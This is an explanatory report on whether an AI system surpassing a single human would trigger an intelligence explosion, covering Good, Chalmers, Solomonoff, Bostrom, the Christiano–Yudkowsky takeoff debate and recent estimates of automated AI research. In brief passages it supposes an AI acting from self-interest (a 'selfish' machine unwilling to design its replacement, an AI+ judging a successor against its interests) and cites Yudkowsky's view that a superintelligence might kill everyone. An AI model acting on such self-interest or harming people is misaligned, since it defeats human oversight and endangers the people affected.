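# When a single AI system surpasses a single human in intelligence, and whether an intelligence explosion would follow

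## What it means for a machine to surpass a person

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical event in which AI systems become so good at building AI systems that progress in the field speeds up enormously. The statistician I. J. Good introduced the phrase in 1965, when he argued that a machine able to outdo any person at every intellectual task would also outdo people at designing machines. For decades, few academics took up the idea. The philosopher David Chalmers observed in *The Singularity* (2010) that most of the discussion had taken place on internet forums, in popular books and at privately organised workshops. The leading AI companies now aim to automate their own research. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), written by 22 people from universities, policy institutes and AI companies, urges governments to prepare for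 the possibility.

Much of the disagreement over whether machines will surpass humans is about words. People often have different comparisons in mind when they say "surpass", and at least two technical terms in the debate have two meanings each.

### Intelligence, judged by behaviour

Saying that a machine has surpassed a person requires a scale that can measure both. IQ does not work because it ranks a person against a group of other people, with the average fixed at 100. Legg and Hutter (2007) pointed out in *Universal Intelligence* that such a ranking suits machines badly, because some machines may outperform others by many orders of magnitude and the whole distribution shifts as technology advances. They gathered definitions from psychologists and AI researchers and used what these had in common to write their own: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range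 of environments." *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) ranks this among the definitions closest to a consensus.

The words "wide range" matter most here. A pocket calculator beats everyone at arithmetic, and a chess program can win largely by brute-force search, but each fails at nearly everything else. Legg and Hutter also turned their definition into an equation. It adds up an agent's scores across a very large class of environments that a computer could simulate, giving each environment a weight that depends on how complex it is. The equation defines intelligence precisely, but it isn't a practical test, because no computer program can work out its measure of complexity in general and so nobody can calculate the total exactly. If a machine is better than a person at some things and worse at others, whether it counts as "smarter" depends on the weights, which people usually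 leave unstated.

This definition leaves out consciousness and understanding, and some philosophers object to that. John Searle argued in 1980 that a system could appear intelligent without understanding anything. Ned Block described a machine that passes for intelligent in conversation by looking up every reply in an impossibly large table. Legg and Hutter reply that if understanding improves what a system can do, a measure of performance already captures it, and if it doesn't, it has no practical importance for someone who wants to build capable machines. Chalmers, who thinks consciousness is a serious problem in its own right, also sets it aside here, because systems that produce apparently superintelligent outputs would transform the world whether or not they were conscious.

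The case for leaving consciousness out is even stronger for an intelligence explosion, because consciousness does not change how fast machines improve. Better designs for AI systems would drive the acceleration, and a method that halves the cost of training a model does so whether or not its inventor felt anything. Whether machines have experiences may still matter a great deal for how people should treat them.

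### How developers make AI systems and improve them

Today's leading AI systems are neural networks, huge collections of numbers that turn an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. Developers start with more or less arbitrary numbers and refine them through *training*, an automated procedure that repeatedly shows the network examples, measures its errors and adjusts the numbers slightly to reduce those errors. For a language model, the basic task is to predict the next fragment of a text. Training one of the most capable models can take three months or more.

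*Compute* is computing hardware and the time used on it. Developers need it to train a system, to run the trained system (called inference), and to run experiments that show which new ideas work. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) treats these as separate ingredients, because a shortage of any one could hold up progress even where the others are plentiful.

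An *algorithm* is a step-by-step procedure, and in this debate the word mostly means the methods developers use to train and run their networks. Better algorithms get the same result from less compute. According to Cunningham and colleagues, training a model to predict text as well as GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, takes about one seven-hundredth as much compute in 2026 as it did then. Economists call the inverse of the compute needed for a given level of capability *algorithmic efficiency*, so by this measure efficiency has risen about 700-fold in seven years. Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge that a fuller account would also cover what models can do with their skill at prediction, and whether the savings depend on the size of the system.

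Language models also need data. They first learned from internet text and demonstrations by human experts, both of which are limited. Chan and colleagues cite a projection that internet data will grow too slowly to sustain even the current rate of progress past 2028. They add that people may struggle to write useful demonstrations for systems more skilled than themselves.

Developers have found a partial way round this in *reinforcement learning*, in which a system tries something, receives a reward if it worked, and becomes more likely to do it again. In mathematics and programming, a computer can often check the result, for example by running a program's tests. The model can then make many attempts and learn from the successful ones, without human examples to copy. How widely the method can be applied is an open question. A biology experiment may take weeks, cost a lot and give an ambiguous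 answer. According to Chan and colleagues, much of AI research is more like programming, since a system can change a piece of training code, run it and see whether the change helped.

Doing that takes more than answering a question. It takes an *agent*, which in current usage is an AI model run in a loop with tools: it writes some code, executes it, reads the error message, revises the code and carries on until it has finished a task of many steps. (Legg and Hutter use "agent" far more broadly, for anything that acts in an environment, flies included. From here on the word has the narrower, engineering sense.)

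### One person, one laboratory, all of humanity

Chalmers set out the comparison between one machine and one person most carefully. He wrote "AI" for a system at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++" for one as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. These definitions depend on his stated assumption that intelligence is a real property and that one system can have more of it than another. He treated speed separately, so a machine that thought the same thoughts ten times as fast would not count as more intelligent, though it would get more work done.

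No single person builds a leading AI system. Frontier companies employ thousands of researchers, who divide up the work and correct each other's mistakes. Suppose a machine appeared tomorrow that was slightly better at AI research than the best of them, but so expensive to run that the company could afford only one. The company would have gained one outstanding researcher. It would be odd to say that the machine had surpassed the company, or to expect it to replace everyone's work, because outdoing a research organisation is much harder than outdoing any one of its members.

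A company that has trained a network can run as many copies as its chips allow, so the assumption of a single copy is artificial, and AI is also compared with humanity as a whole. Chan and colleagues roughly estimate that OpenAI has enough compute to generate about 10 trillion tokens a day (a token is the small fragment of text that a language model handles at each step). On a set of AI research tasks with runs of up to eight hours, models produced about 500,000 tokens per run, which they treat as equivalent to one researcher's working day. Dividing the first figure by the second gives the equivalent of 20 million researchers. They allow for an error of a factor of ten in either direction, which gives a range of 2 million to 200 million.

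Chan and colleagues reach this result by assuming that a system with the skill of a top researcher would cost about as much to run as today's systems do, which may turn out false. They also count all of the company's capacity for running models, including whatever now serves its customers. And a headcount doesn't measure what such a workforce could achieve, because researchers duplicate one another's efforts and, as Chan and colleagues note, even an enormous number of mediocre researchers might be no substitute for one genius.

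The three comparisons can therefore give different answers at the same time. Many cheap copies of a system might together do more AI research than a whole laboratory, even if each is weaker than the best human researchers. A single, very expensive system might surpass every living person but barely change the laboratory's output. Good's argument starts from a machine that surpasses any one person, so applying it to real AI companies requires saying how many copies there are and what they cost.

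### Two meanings of "crossover"

From here on, *crossover* means the point at which one AI system is more intelligent than one human. Whether a single such point exists is disputed.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom used the word "crossover" differently in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. *Superintelligence 6*, a post for an online reading group on the book, quotes his definition of crossover as the point beyond which a system's further improvement is "mainly driven by the system's own actions" rather than by work that others do on it. He placed crossover after the arrival of human-level machines and before two later stages: a single system as capable as all of human civilisation, and then what he called strong superintelligence.

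The same post illustrates the idea with Google, whose staff spend perhaps 0.5 per cent of their working hours searching the internet. If Google made its search engine 10 per cent faster to use, they would save 0.05 per cent of their time and produce the next improvement 1.0005 times as fast. This feedback loop is too weak for anyone to notice. Google would reach Bostrom's crossover only if its products supplied most of what goes into making its products.

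A machine could be more intelligent than any person and still fall well short of Bostrom's threshold, because people would still supply most of the ideas, data, chips and electricity. AI might also reach that threshold without any system being cleverer than a good engineer, if large numbers of systems took over most of the work of AI research. Below, this report names Bostrom wherever it means his threshold.

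### What counts as an explosion

*Recursive self-improvement* is a process in which AI systems help to build better AI systems, which then help to build still better ones, with or without human help. Cunningham and colleagues found that some writers apply the term to any technology that contributes to its own improvement, which would include almost every technology in history. Favaro and Clark, writing for the AI company Anthropic in 2026, reserved it for a technology that has fully automated its own improvement. The definition used here falls between these two, and recursive self-improvement in this sense need not lead to anything dramatic. Similarly, engineers have long used better computer chips to run the tools with which they design the next chips.

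Chan and colleagues define an *intelligence explosion* as an AI-driven acceleration of AI progress that compresses years of advances into months or less. If AI progress ran at ten times its present pace, for example, a year's worth would take about five weeks. Chan and colleagues concede that their definition is hard to turn into a precise test. Someone would have to decide how much progress counts as a year's worth.

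Cunningham and colleagues reserve "intelligence explosion" for a much stronger claim, that AI capabilities go to infinity in finite time. Physical limits would eventually stop such growth, as Chalmers and Chan and colleagues both accept. The older word "singularity" is also ambiguous. Chalmers found it used for rapid and unpredictable technological change, for Good's explosion, and for literal divergence to infinity. From here on, this report uses "intelligence explosion" as Chan and colleagues do, to mean years of progress compressed into months, and calls the mathematical extreme "singular growth". The distinction matters because a writer can dismiss an explosion in the mathematical sense and still expect one in the other.

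Cunningham and colleagues study a weaker condition, *self-sustaining acceleration*, in which AI progress speeds up even if human labour and compute stop growing. An explosion driven by software alone would require this, but it could also occur without one if progress sped up by only a few per cent a year.

### Why software can feed back faster than chips

AI systems could speed up their own development by improving hardware or software. If an AI system designed a better chip overnight, companies would still have to manufacture it and build facilities to house it, and Chan and colleagues note that these cycles typically last years. Software improvements are changes to code, data or working methods, which a company can apply to machines it already owns.

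How soon a software improvement speeds up further research depends on the kind of improvement. If agents discover how to run an existing model on half the compute, the company can almost immediately run twice as many agents on the same chips and put them all to work on the next discovery. If they discover how to *train* a model on half the compute, the same chips can produce a more capable model, but only after another training run, which may take months. Developers can shorten the wait by improving a model they have already trained, though nobody knows how much improvement this can yield. Software research also uses compute for experiments, so the number of chips available might limit progress even when no one is waiting for new ones. Still, a cycle of software improvement that takes days or months could repeat many times before a new chip factory opened, which is why most of the recent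 argument concerns software.

People who follow Good's reasoning hold that once a machine surpasses the best human designers, it will design a better machine, and an intelligence explosion will follow. Others expect AI research to accelerate as systems take over one part of the work after another, without crossing any decisive threshold. Sceptics of both views hold that a machine gains only the capabilities that people deliberately design into it, so surpassing a person at some tasks, including programming, would not lead to further gains in capability.

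## The view that the crossing sets off an explosion

### Good's three sentences

Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one "that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". He argued that since "the design of machines is one of these intellectual activities", such a machine could design even better machines. He concluded that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow, that human intelligence would fall far behind, and that the first ultraintelligent machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make".

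Set out in steps, the argument runs like this:

1. An ultraintelligent machine far surpasses every person at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. An ultraintelligent machine can therefore design better machines than any person can.
4. People designed the ultraintelligent machine, so it can design a machine better than itself.
5. That machine can design a better one still, and so can each of its successors.
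6. An intelligence explosion follows.

Good did not spell out steps 4 and 5. Chalmers, who quotes the passage in full, filled them in.

Good also said nothing here about how large each improvement would be or how long it would take. Improvements might add up to very little if they kept shrinking, and even large ones would not produce years of progress in months if each took thirty years. He assumed that the machine would have the money, materials and electricity to build its designs, and that it would build them. Good (1962) had already addressed the second assumption in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*. He imagined a "selfish" machine that might not wish to design its own replacement, and suggested that people could let it improve itself instead, for example by becoming larger.

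Good's definition requires much more than the crossover, because a machine slightly more intelligent than one human does not "far surpass" everyone at everything. In an earlier version of the argument, *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, Good (1959) wrote that a machine that was merely "good enough" could design an even better one, and that an explosion would then "clearly occur". The computing pioneer Alan Turing had already said in 1951 that machines, once they had begun to think, would soon "outstrip our feeble powers" (quoted in Muehlhauser 2012, *AI Risk & Opportunity*).

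The science fiction writer Vernor Vinge later made the crossing central in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), calling superhuman intellect the essence of the Singularity. He thought that without it the world would get only a glut of technical riches that it never properly absorbed. People who hold this view have often been wrong about dates. In 1962 Good guessed that the machine would arrive in 1978, and by 1965 he expected it before the end of the century. He underestimated how hard it would be to build, but that is little evidence about whether an explosion would follow if somebody built it.

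### From AI to AI+ to AI++

Chalmers rewrote the argument so that anyone who rejected the conclusion would have to say which premise was false. With AI, AI+ and AI++ again standing for human-level, greater-than-human and far-greater-than-human intelligence, his premises are:

1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.

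By "before long" he meant within centuries, and by "soon after" within decades, which he considered cautious. Each premise holds only "absent defeaters", where a defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems, human or artificial, from using their ability to create other intelligent systems. Examples include a nuclear war or a decision to abandon the research.

Chalmers gave two arguments for the first premise. The brain appears to be a machine, so people should eventually be able to emulate it. And evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers with foresight should be able to produce it faster. He put the chance of human-level AI before 2100 at somewhat over one half, although he said in 2010 that he would be surprised to see it within three decades.

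The second premise depends on how people build the first human-level system. Chalmers calls a method *extendible* if its users can easily improve it to produce more intelligent systems. Biological reproduction creates human-level intelligence, but parents can't have cleverer children by getting better at reproduction. Brain emulation has a similar limit, because a more faithful copy of a brain is no cleverer than the original. Machine learning, which produced today's leading systems, looks extendible because developers can improve the learning procedure or run it for longer.

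The third premise uses Good's reasoning. Suppose that human designers build the first AI+, that this machine builds a better one, and so on. For the sequence to reach superintelligence, each machine has to build a successor that improves on it by about as much as it improved on its own maker. This assumes what Chalmers calls the *proportionality thesis*, that increases in intelligence always lead to proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. If every generation is 10 per cent more intelligent than the one before, the total gain passes a hundredfold after 49 generations. The thesis only has to hold for one type of machine that people can build, and for enough generations to reach superintelligence.

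Whether the thesis holds depends on the scale used to measure intelligence. If each machine scores 10 per cent higher than the last on one scale, each gains the same number of points on a logarithmic version of that scale, so the percentage gain shrinks. Chalmers accepts this and restricts the argument to scales that match people's intuitive judgements of intelligence. This restriction is reasonable, but it makes the thesis hard to test, because "10 per cent more intelligent" has no agreed meaning on any existing scale.

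### The obstacles Chalmers saw

Chalmers also listed ways an explosion might fail to happen, some of which he called structural. Human intelligence might already be close to the highest level possible, though he thought this unlikely because it would be surprising if evolution had stopped there. People might be unable to build anything more intelligent than themselves. Or returns might diminish, so that a 10 per cent gain leads to a 5 per cent gain in the next generation, then 2.5 per cent, and so on. The total improvement would then never exceed about 21 per cent, however many generations followed.

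He considered diminishing returns the most serious structural obstacle. In reply, he argued that Turing and an average human differ fairly little in ability on any broad scale, yet the difference in what they designed was between "a computer and nothing of importance". This example is weaker evidence than it looks because it doesn't isolate what one person's intelligence contributed. Turing worked within a community of mathematicians and engineers, and several teams built the early electronic computers. *Against the singularity hypothesis* (Thorstad, 2022) rejects the growth assumptions behind the argument as scientifically implausible.

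Another possible obstacle is weak correlation between abilities. One ability might reinforce itself without improving others, so that machines became ever better programmers but no better at medicine or diplomacy. Chalmers regarded the strength of these correlations as an open question, but suspected that enough of them would hold to make any explosion an interesting one.

Chalmers considered the most serious obstacles to be those that stop people or machines from using abilities they have. Resources could run out, as they do in most feedback loops in nature, though he expected energy supplies to last for many generations of machines. He thought a lack of motivation was a more likely obstacle. People might decide not to build such systems, governments might forbid them, or an AI+ might conclude that creating a successor was against its own interests. When Chalmers discussed this with cadets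 and staff at the West Point military academy, they agreed that the United States would not block the research, because that would make a foreign power more likely to build such systems first.

### Why a machine would not settle at the human level

People who expect an explosion argue that the human level matters to humans but has no special place on the scale of intelligence, so there is no reason to expect machines to level off there. Good argued in 1962 that the main difficulty was to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, since evolution took billions of years to produce a human baby and only the last million or so were spent in human form. He thought a machine with a baby's latent intelligence would then cost many times as much, but that a "further small percentage increase in cost" would be enough for a baby Newton. If ordinary and brilliant people are that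 close together on a long scale, a steadily improving machine will not take long to get from one level to the other.

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, made a related argument from human ancestry. Evolution did not take ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, so he saw no sign that each gain in intelligence had been harder than the last. He admitted that this was "incredibly oversimplified". The argument also concerns what was hard for natural selection, which may differ from what is hard for an engineer.

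Machines would also have practical advantages. Yudkowsky notes that computer processors carry out billions of operations a second, one after another, whereas a neuron needs at least a millisecond to recover after it fires, a ratio of about a million to one. This doesn't mean that a machine would think a million times as fast as a person, because a machine may need many operations to do the work of one neuron, and the brain runs billions of neurons at once.

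Copying is easier to count on. In *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (1985), the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff observed that training the first very intelligent machine would cost a great deal but training the next would cost very little, because the owners could transfer the first machine's memory to it. Universities, by contrast, have to train every physicist from the beginning. Solomonoff also expected a machine that could read English to learn from electronic databases all over the world and rapidly become better at solving problems.

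Machines could also pool what they know more easily than people can. Good remarked that human committees have to communicate through speech, which is slow, and that if machines communicated closely enough it would be "a matter of definition whether we had one machine or several". Solomonoff preferred two experts in the same head to two in the same room, and believed that making one machine n times as large would multiply its scientific output by much more than n. Their only evidence was the observation that human scientists do better when they communicate well. But Good also suggested in a note that a brain above a certain size might run into organisational problems it could not overcome, as large companies and countries do.

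An AI system may also be easier to modify than a human brain. Yudkowsky described the biological brain as "undocumented spaghetti code" (a tangle that nobody can follow) running on filaments so fine that reading them takes great medical ingenuity. Humans have invented agriculture, science and computers, but have had no way to use them to give themselves larger brains, faster neurons or better-organised neural circuits. An AI system's developers could make comparable changes to it, and eventually the system might make them itself. Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon's survey *Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import* (2012) lists copying and editing among the advantages of a digital mind, along with the possibility of giving many copies the same goals so that they do not work against one another.

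Yudkowsky thinks that better-designed minds would matter most, followed by larger or faster minds, and then extra workers. He relies mainly on a comparison with chimpanzees. Human brains have about four times the volume of chimpanzee brains, but he attributes most of the difference in ability to how the brains work. No number of chimpanzees could match the intellectual output of one human. He concedes that he has no data to calculate the returns from design, size, speed or numbers.

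### Why programming was the favourite example

Chalmers showed that the explosion argument can do without the idea of general intelligence. It needs only some ability which, as it increases, brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to create systems that have it. He called this a self-amplifying capacity and gave programming as his example. An AI system is itself a program, so one that programs well enough could produce a better programmer, whereas skill at surgery doesn't by itself produce better surgeons. For the result to matter outside computing, other abilities that people care about have to rise with programming ability, at least loosely.

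Good proposed something similar in 1962. He would educate the machine, "teach it its own construction" and ask it to design a larger and far more economical one. Yudkowsky later gave the name *seed AI* to a program built to understand and modify itself. Its makers would not need to give it superhuman ability, only enough to read its own source code, find the faults, rewrite the code and repeat the process with the improved version. Chalmers also accepts that the loop could in principle start below the human level, though he does not think it obvious that any such system exists.

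In *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (2007), Yudkowsky suggested giving a seed AI a dedicated sense for code, which he called a codic modality. People have a large brain region for vision and can see a chair without consciously working out where its edges are. They have no such region for code, so programmers have to reason slowly through how one line affects another. An AI with a codic modality might perceive a program's structure as directly as a person sees a chair. It could then be far better than humans at programming while still well behind them at most other things, and it could use that skill to improve its own design.

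Early attempts at self-improving programs went badly. Solomonoff reported that the computer scientists Allen Newell and Herbert Simon tried and failed to make their General Problem Solver improve its own methods. Douglas Lenat's program Eurisko succeeded in several problem areas but could not devise good rules of thumb for itself. Those programs were very weak by today's standards, so their failure is little evidence of what a skilled programming system could do.

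The picture of a machine debugging its own mind doesn't quite fit present systems for another reason. Most of a neural network's ability lies in the numbers that training produced, and nobody can yet read and repair those line by line, as a programmer repairs source code. An AI system that rewrote "its own code" today would mostly be changing the software that trains or runs it, and changes to the training software could not make it more capable until the next training run.

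### How fast the steps could come

Growth depends both on how much each improvement yields and on how soon the next one can begin. Yudkowsky illustrated this with the first nuclear reactor, which physicists started at the University of Chicago in December 1942. Each neutron led to an average of k new neutrons. With k at 1.0006, just above the threshold of 1 for growth, the reaction doubled every two minutes because a small share of the neutrons arrived late. If all the neutrons had arrived promptly, the reaction would have doubled every tenth of a second at the same k.

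Yudkowsky used the reactor to illustrate three possibilities, not as evidence about AI. Improvements could die out, just sustain themselves, or return far more than was put in, with almost no delay. The last is his intelligence explosion. The short delay is also why he expects gains from software to come before gains from new chips. A gain of 0.1 per cent an hour, reinvested every hour for a year, would multiply the starting capability about 6,300 times. An investment that returned a hundredfold at the end of the year would yield far less. This assumes that gains of the same size can be found thousands of times in a row.

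Bostrom, in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, had defined superintelligence as an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field, social skills included. In his 2014 book he wrote the speed of the approach to it as a ratio:

rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

*Optimisation power* is the amount of skilled effort put into improving the system, by people or by the system itself. *Recalcitrance* is how hard the system is to improve. Suppose the machine supplies most of the effort, so that optimisation power rises in proportion to its intelligence. If recalcitrance stays constant, intelligence doubles at regular intervals. If recalcitrance rises as fast as intelligence, the machine gains the same amount every year. If recalcitrance falls, each doubling takes less time than the last. Bostrom's ratio helps locate a disagreement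 but can't settle it, because nobody knows in advance how recalcitrance will change.

A separate argument concerns speed alone. Chalmers calls it the speed explosion and traces it to Solomonoff, though the best-known version is one that Yudkowsky wrote in 1996. Suppose that designers with human minds need two years of work to double the speed of computers. Now let the designers be programs that run on those computers. The first doubling takes them two years. They then think twice as fast, so the next takes one year, the one after that six months, then three months. The total is

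2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years,

however many doublings there are. After ten of them the machines run 1,024 times as fast, and about a day and a half of the four years remains. The designers never become any cleverer in this example. It works only if thinking is all that holds up the next computer, which leaves out the time it takes to manufacture chips.

Solomonoff's own model from 1985 is more careful. He let c stand for the size of the computer science community, human and artificial, and x for the computing power that a dollar buys. Both start at 1. R is annual spending on artificial researchers. His two equations are

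dc/dt = R·x

d(ln x)/dt = A·c

By the first, the community grows faster when money buys more computing power. By the second, computing power gets cheaper faster when the community is larger. Solomonoff set A at 0.1733, so that a community of constant size 1 would halve the cost of computing every four years, roughly the trend at the time. Combining the equations gives

dc/dt = A(c² − 1)/2 + R

Because c appears squared, each doubling of the community eventually makes it grow about four times as fast, and c reaches infinity at a finite date. This singular growth happens at any positive level of spending. If one year's budget can buy, at the starting price, machines equal to the entire human community, c reaches infinity in four to five years. With a tenth of that budget it takes about 11 years, and with a hundredth about 21.

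Solomonoff did not believe in the infinity. He wrote that such results usually mean the equations have broken down, and that the weak point was the assumption that computing would keep getting exponentially cheaper. It had done so until then only because radically new technologies kept arriving, from vacuum tubes to transistors to integrated circuits. He still thought at least hundredfold growth within the 11 years was very likely. The second equation also assumes, though he did not discuss it, that a researcher late in the process makes as much difference as one at the start.

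### One designer among thousands

In Solomonoff's timetable, the acceleration begins perhaps ten years after a machine reaches the human level. He expected people and machines to spend those years building ten thousand duplicates of that machine. Artificial researchers would then match the human community, and the time needed to halve the cost of computing would fall from four years to two. By the same rule, adding a single human-level machine to a community of ten thousand would shorten those four years by about three and a half hours.

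Good's argument has a problem at the same point. His machine outdoes "any man", meaning any one person, and step 4 then relies on people having designed it. But they designed it together, and a machine that outdoes each of them need not outdo the whole group. If a field has 5,000 designers of equal ability and gains a machine that does the work of ten, its output rises by 0.2 per cent. The next machine then arrives only slightly sooner, which is not an intelligence explosion.

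Yudkowsky presented this objection as part of a position he tentatively attributed to the economist Robin Hanson, which holds that no single agent contributes more than a tiny fraction of progress in computer science, and that the arrival of human-equivalent AI would not change that. He answers that the machine's quality could make numbers irrelevant, as it does between humans and chimpanzees. That may be right for a machine as far above us as we are above chimpanzees, but it doesn't meet the objection for a machine that has only just overtaken the best human designer. Good's words "far surpass" are important here because they require the larger margin.

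A machine that has only just surpassed a person in intelligence would need some other way to multiply its output before it could set off an explosion. It might run much faster than a person, or its owners might afford thousands of copies and find useful work for all of them.

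## The view that AI research accelerates without a decisive crossing

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, argued in his 2018 post *Takeoff Speeds* that AI would speed up AI research well before any machine overtook the best human designers. He wrote that AI which is only "mediocre at self-improvement" will come before AI that excels at it. Companies would use the mediocre system because even a modest speed-up is worth a lot of money. By the time the better system arrived, research would already be moving faster, partly because of earlier systems. An intelligence explosion could still follow, but it would not begin when an AI first surpassed a single human. Yudkowsky (2021) later answered the post passage by passage.

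### Christiano's test

*Takeoff* usually means the passage from AI having little influence on the world to AI having overwhelming influence. Christiano calls his view "slow takeoff". By his test, which the research group AI Impacts quotes in full, takeoff is slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year. An economy growing at 3 per cent a year takes about 23 years to double. Doubling in four years requires about 19 per cent a year, and doubling in one year requires 100 per cent. Christiano therefore expects several years of extraordinary growth before growth reaches 100 per cent a year.

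"Slow" is a confusing word for this kind of takeoff. According to AI Impacts, Bostrom used it for a takeoff lasting decades or centuries and called one lasting months or years "moderate". Christiano pointed out that a slow takeoff means AI changes the world sooner, because the systems that come before superintelligence already have large effects.

The test measures economic output, which might not keep pace with AI research. Yudkowsky thinks regulation will hold the economy back. He says researchers can already design a vaccine in a day, and the rest of the wait is due to bureaucracy. He expects growth to stay at about 5 per cent a year until a superintelligence suddenly kills everyone. In a less drastic case, an AI company might speed up its own research tenfold while most of the economy carried on as before. Christiano could then be right about AI research even though economic output didn't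 grow in the way his test requires.

In the 2021 exchange he described what he thought the crossing would look like. AI's output in a given field rises gradually until it is comparable to that of humans, and from then on it takes perhaps a year, rather than weeks, to double its impact. Suppose that people in some field produce 100 units of progress a year, and that AI produces 12.5 units in the first year and twice as much each year after that:

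| Year | People | AI | Total | Growth in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 12.5 | 112.5 | |
| 2 | 100 | 25 | 125 | 11% |
| 3 | 100 | 50 | 150 | 20% |
| 4 | 100 | 100 | 200 | 33% |
| 5 | 100 | 200 | 300 | 50% |
| 6 | 100 | 400 | 500 | 67% |

AI's contribution matches people's in year 4, but the total doesn't jump, and its growth keeps rising as it did before. The example assumes that the two contributions add up and that AI's doubling time stays the same. Christiano thought the doubling time could shorten. Once AI had made the whole field twice as fast, the next doubling might take six months and the one after that three months.

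### Yudkowsky's reply

Yudkowsky agrees that weaker systems will come first, but he doesn't think they have to matter much or come long before stronger ones. He returns to the Chicago reactor, which could almost sustain a chain reaction an hour before it started. Raising the average number of new neutrons per neutron from 0.999 to 1.001 turns a shrinking reaction into a growing one. If self-improvement has a similar threshold, mediocre self-improvers might precede great ones by only a month or an hour.

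The reactor comparison also gives Christiano some support, because people would go on making improvements below the threshold and AI could multiply them. Suppose that each improvement enables AI systems to find k more, and that each of those leads to another k. One human improvement then produces a total of

1 + k + k² + k³ + … = 1/(1 − k)

improvements. The total is 2 when k is 0.5, 10 when k is 0.9 and 100 when k is 0.99. Progress would speed up enormously before the loop could keep going without people. How much warning this gave would depend on how long k took to climb from, say, 0.9 to 1. Christiano expects a slow climb, because he thinks companies will by then have invested trillions of dollars and already made the easy gains. Yudkowsky thinks a small team with a strange prototype could cover the distance before anyone else noticed. Neither answer depends on how the machine's intelligence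 compares with a person's.

Yudkowsky and Christiano also disagreed about what to learn from chimpanzees. Yudkowsky said that chimpanzees have at least 95 per cent of the "brain tech" of humans but nowhere near 10 per cent of their impact on the world. Christiano replied that evolution never selected chimpanzees for usefulness, whereas developers try to make every AI system useful, so usefulness should rise more smoothly. Yudkowsky answered that whatever evolution was selecting for, it found a small change in design that produced a huge range of new abilities, and AI developers could find one too. Human evolution shows that such leaps are possible, but one example is weak evidence of how common they are. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* finds no convincing reason to think a large jump is more likely in AI than in other technologies, where such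 jumps are extremely rare, though it treats the question as open.

Christiano also argued that if one system could improve itself explosively in a day, an earlier and weaker one could have done the same in a month, and would have got there first. But this assumes that people use the earlier system. He accepted that a sudden takeoff would be very likely if people refused or were unable to use AI for AI research, and then one day began to. In *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, a post on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander reports that Christiano still gives a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance.

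Coding assistants have since developed much as he predicted in 2021, when he said that poor ones would give way to slightly less poor ones, and that these would speed up programming very significantly before any explosion. Chan and colleagues report that AI systems now write most of the code at the companies that build them. Yet GPT-6 still fails some debugging tasks that experienced researchers at OpenAI can complete, so AI became useful to AI research before it could do everything those researchers do. This counts only slightly against Yudkowsky, because he had said that neither five years of stagnation nor a massive leap in coding assistants would greatly surprise him. It also doesn't rule out a later threshold.

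### How the loop would work

Chan and colleagues describe a loop with two parts. In the first, AI systems take over a growing share of the tasks that make up AI research, and each generation does them faster and better than the last. Once the systems reach expert level, the company can run as many copies as its chips allow, expanding its research workforce without hiring anyone. In the second part, this workforce builds AI systems that need less computing power, so the company can run more copies, or that are more capable, so each copy does more. Either way, the workforce can do more research in the next round.

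Chan and colleagues think this loop may be stronger than the one in chip design, because AI could do much more of the work. Suppose a research project takes people 100 days, and AI can do some of the tasks in almost no time while people do the rest at their usual pace. The project would take 50 days if AI did half the work, ten days if it did 90 per cent, and one day if it did 99 per cent. Going from 98 to 99 per cent would therefore double the project's speed, while going from 50 to 51 per cent would raise it by only about 2 per cent.

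In this example, much of the acceleration comes late, when AI can do nearly everything. The pace depends on the share of the work that still needs people, and one very expensive machine would barely change that share however clever it was, so the late acceleration doesn't mark a decisive crossing. Christiano expects no jump even at the end, because he thinks people will be adding only modestly to a process's output by the time they leave it. He would be wrong if a few essential tasks still needed people after AI had taken over the rest.

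After full automation, the size of the workforce would depend on how efficient the software is. Chan and colleagues say that at the present rate of efficiency gains, the workforce would grow a hundredfold within months or years, whereas the number of researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow that much. They base this on the price of running a language model at a fixed level of ability, which has fallen by a factor of between 9 and 900 a year, depending on the ability. A hundredfold gain takes about two years at the slower rate and about eight months at the faster one. Some of the fall in price came from better hardware, so software alone would take longer.

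Chan and colleagues argue that a larger workforce would matter by imagining companies with a tenth as many researchers. Progress would probably slow dramatically, as they say, but that doesn't show that ten times as many researchers would speed it up by as much. A company that lost most of its staff would have to drop some of its best projects, while one that gained staff might start with its best remaining ideas and then move on to worse ones. Chan and colleagues include diminishing returns among four frictions and judge, on limited evidence, that the loop could overcome them.

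### Where the millions come from

Chan and colleagues estimate that one company's existing chips could run the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers, compared with the thousands that frontier companies employ today. Their central estimate of 20 million depends on counting 500,000 tokens as one researcher's working day.

That count is the weakest part of the calculation. It comes from runs by existing models, and no one can measure how many tokens a model would need to match a top researcher's day of work until such a model exists. A system with that skill might cost far more to run than today's systems because it might be much larger or need to reason for much longer.

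The company could still run many artificial researchers even if the estimate of their computing needs were far too low. If an expert-level system needed 100 times as much computing per day of work, 20 million researchers would become 200,000. If it needed 1,000 times as much, there would still be 20,000. But the calculation also leaves no computing capacity for the company's customers. If the company reserved nine-tenths for them and each researcher needed 1,000 times as much computing, only 2,000 would remain, about as many as a large laboratory might already employ. More efficient software would raise the number again.

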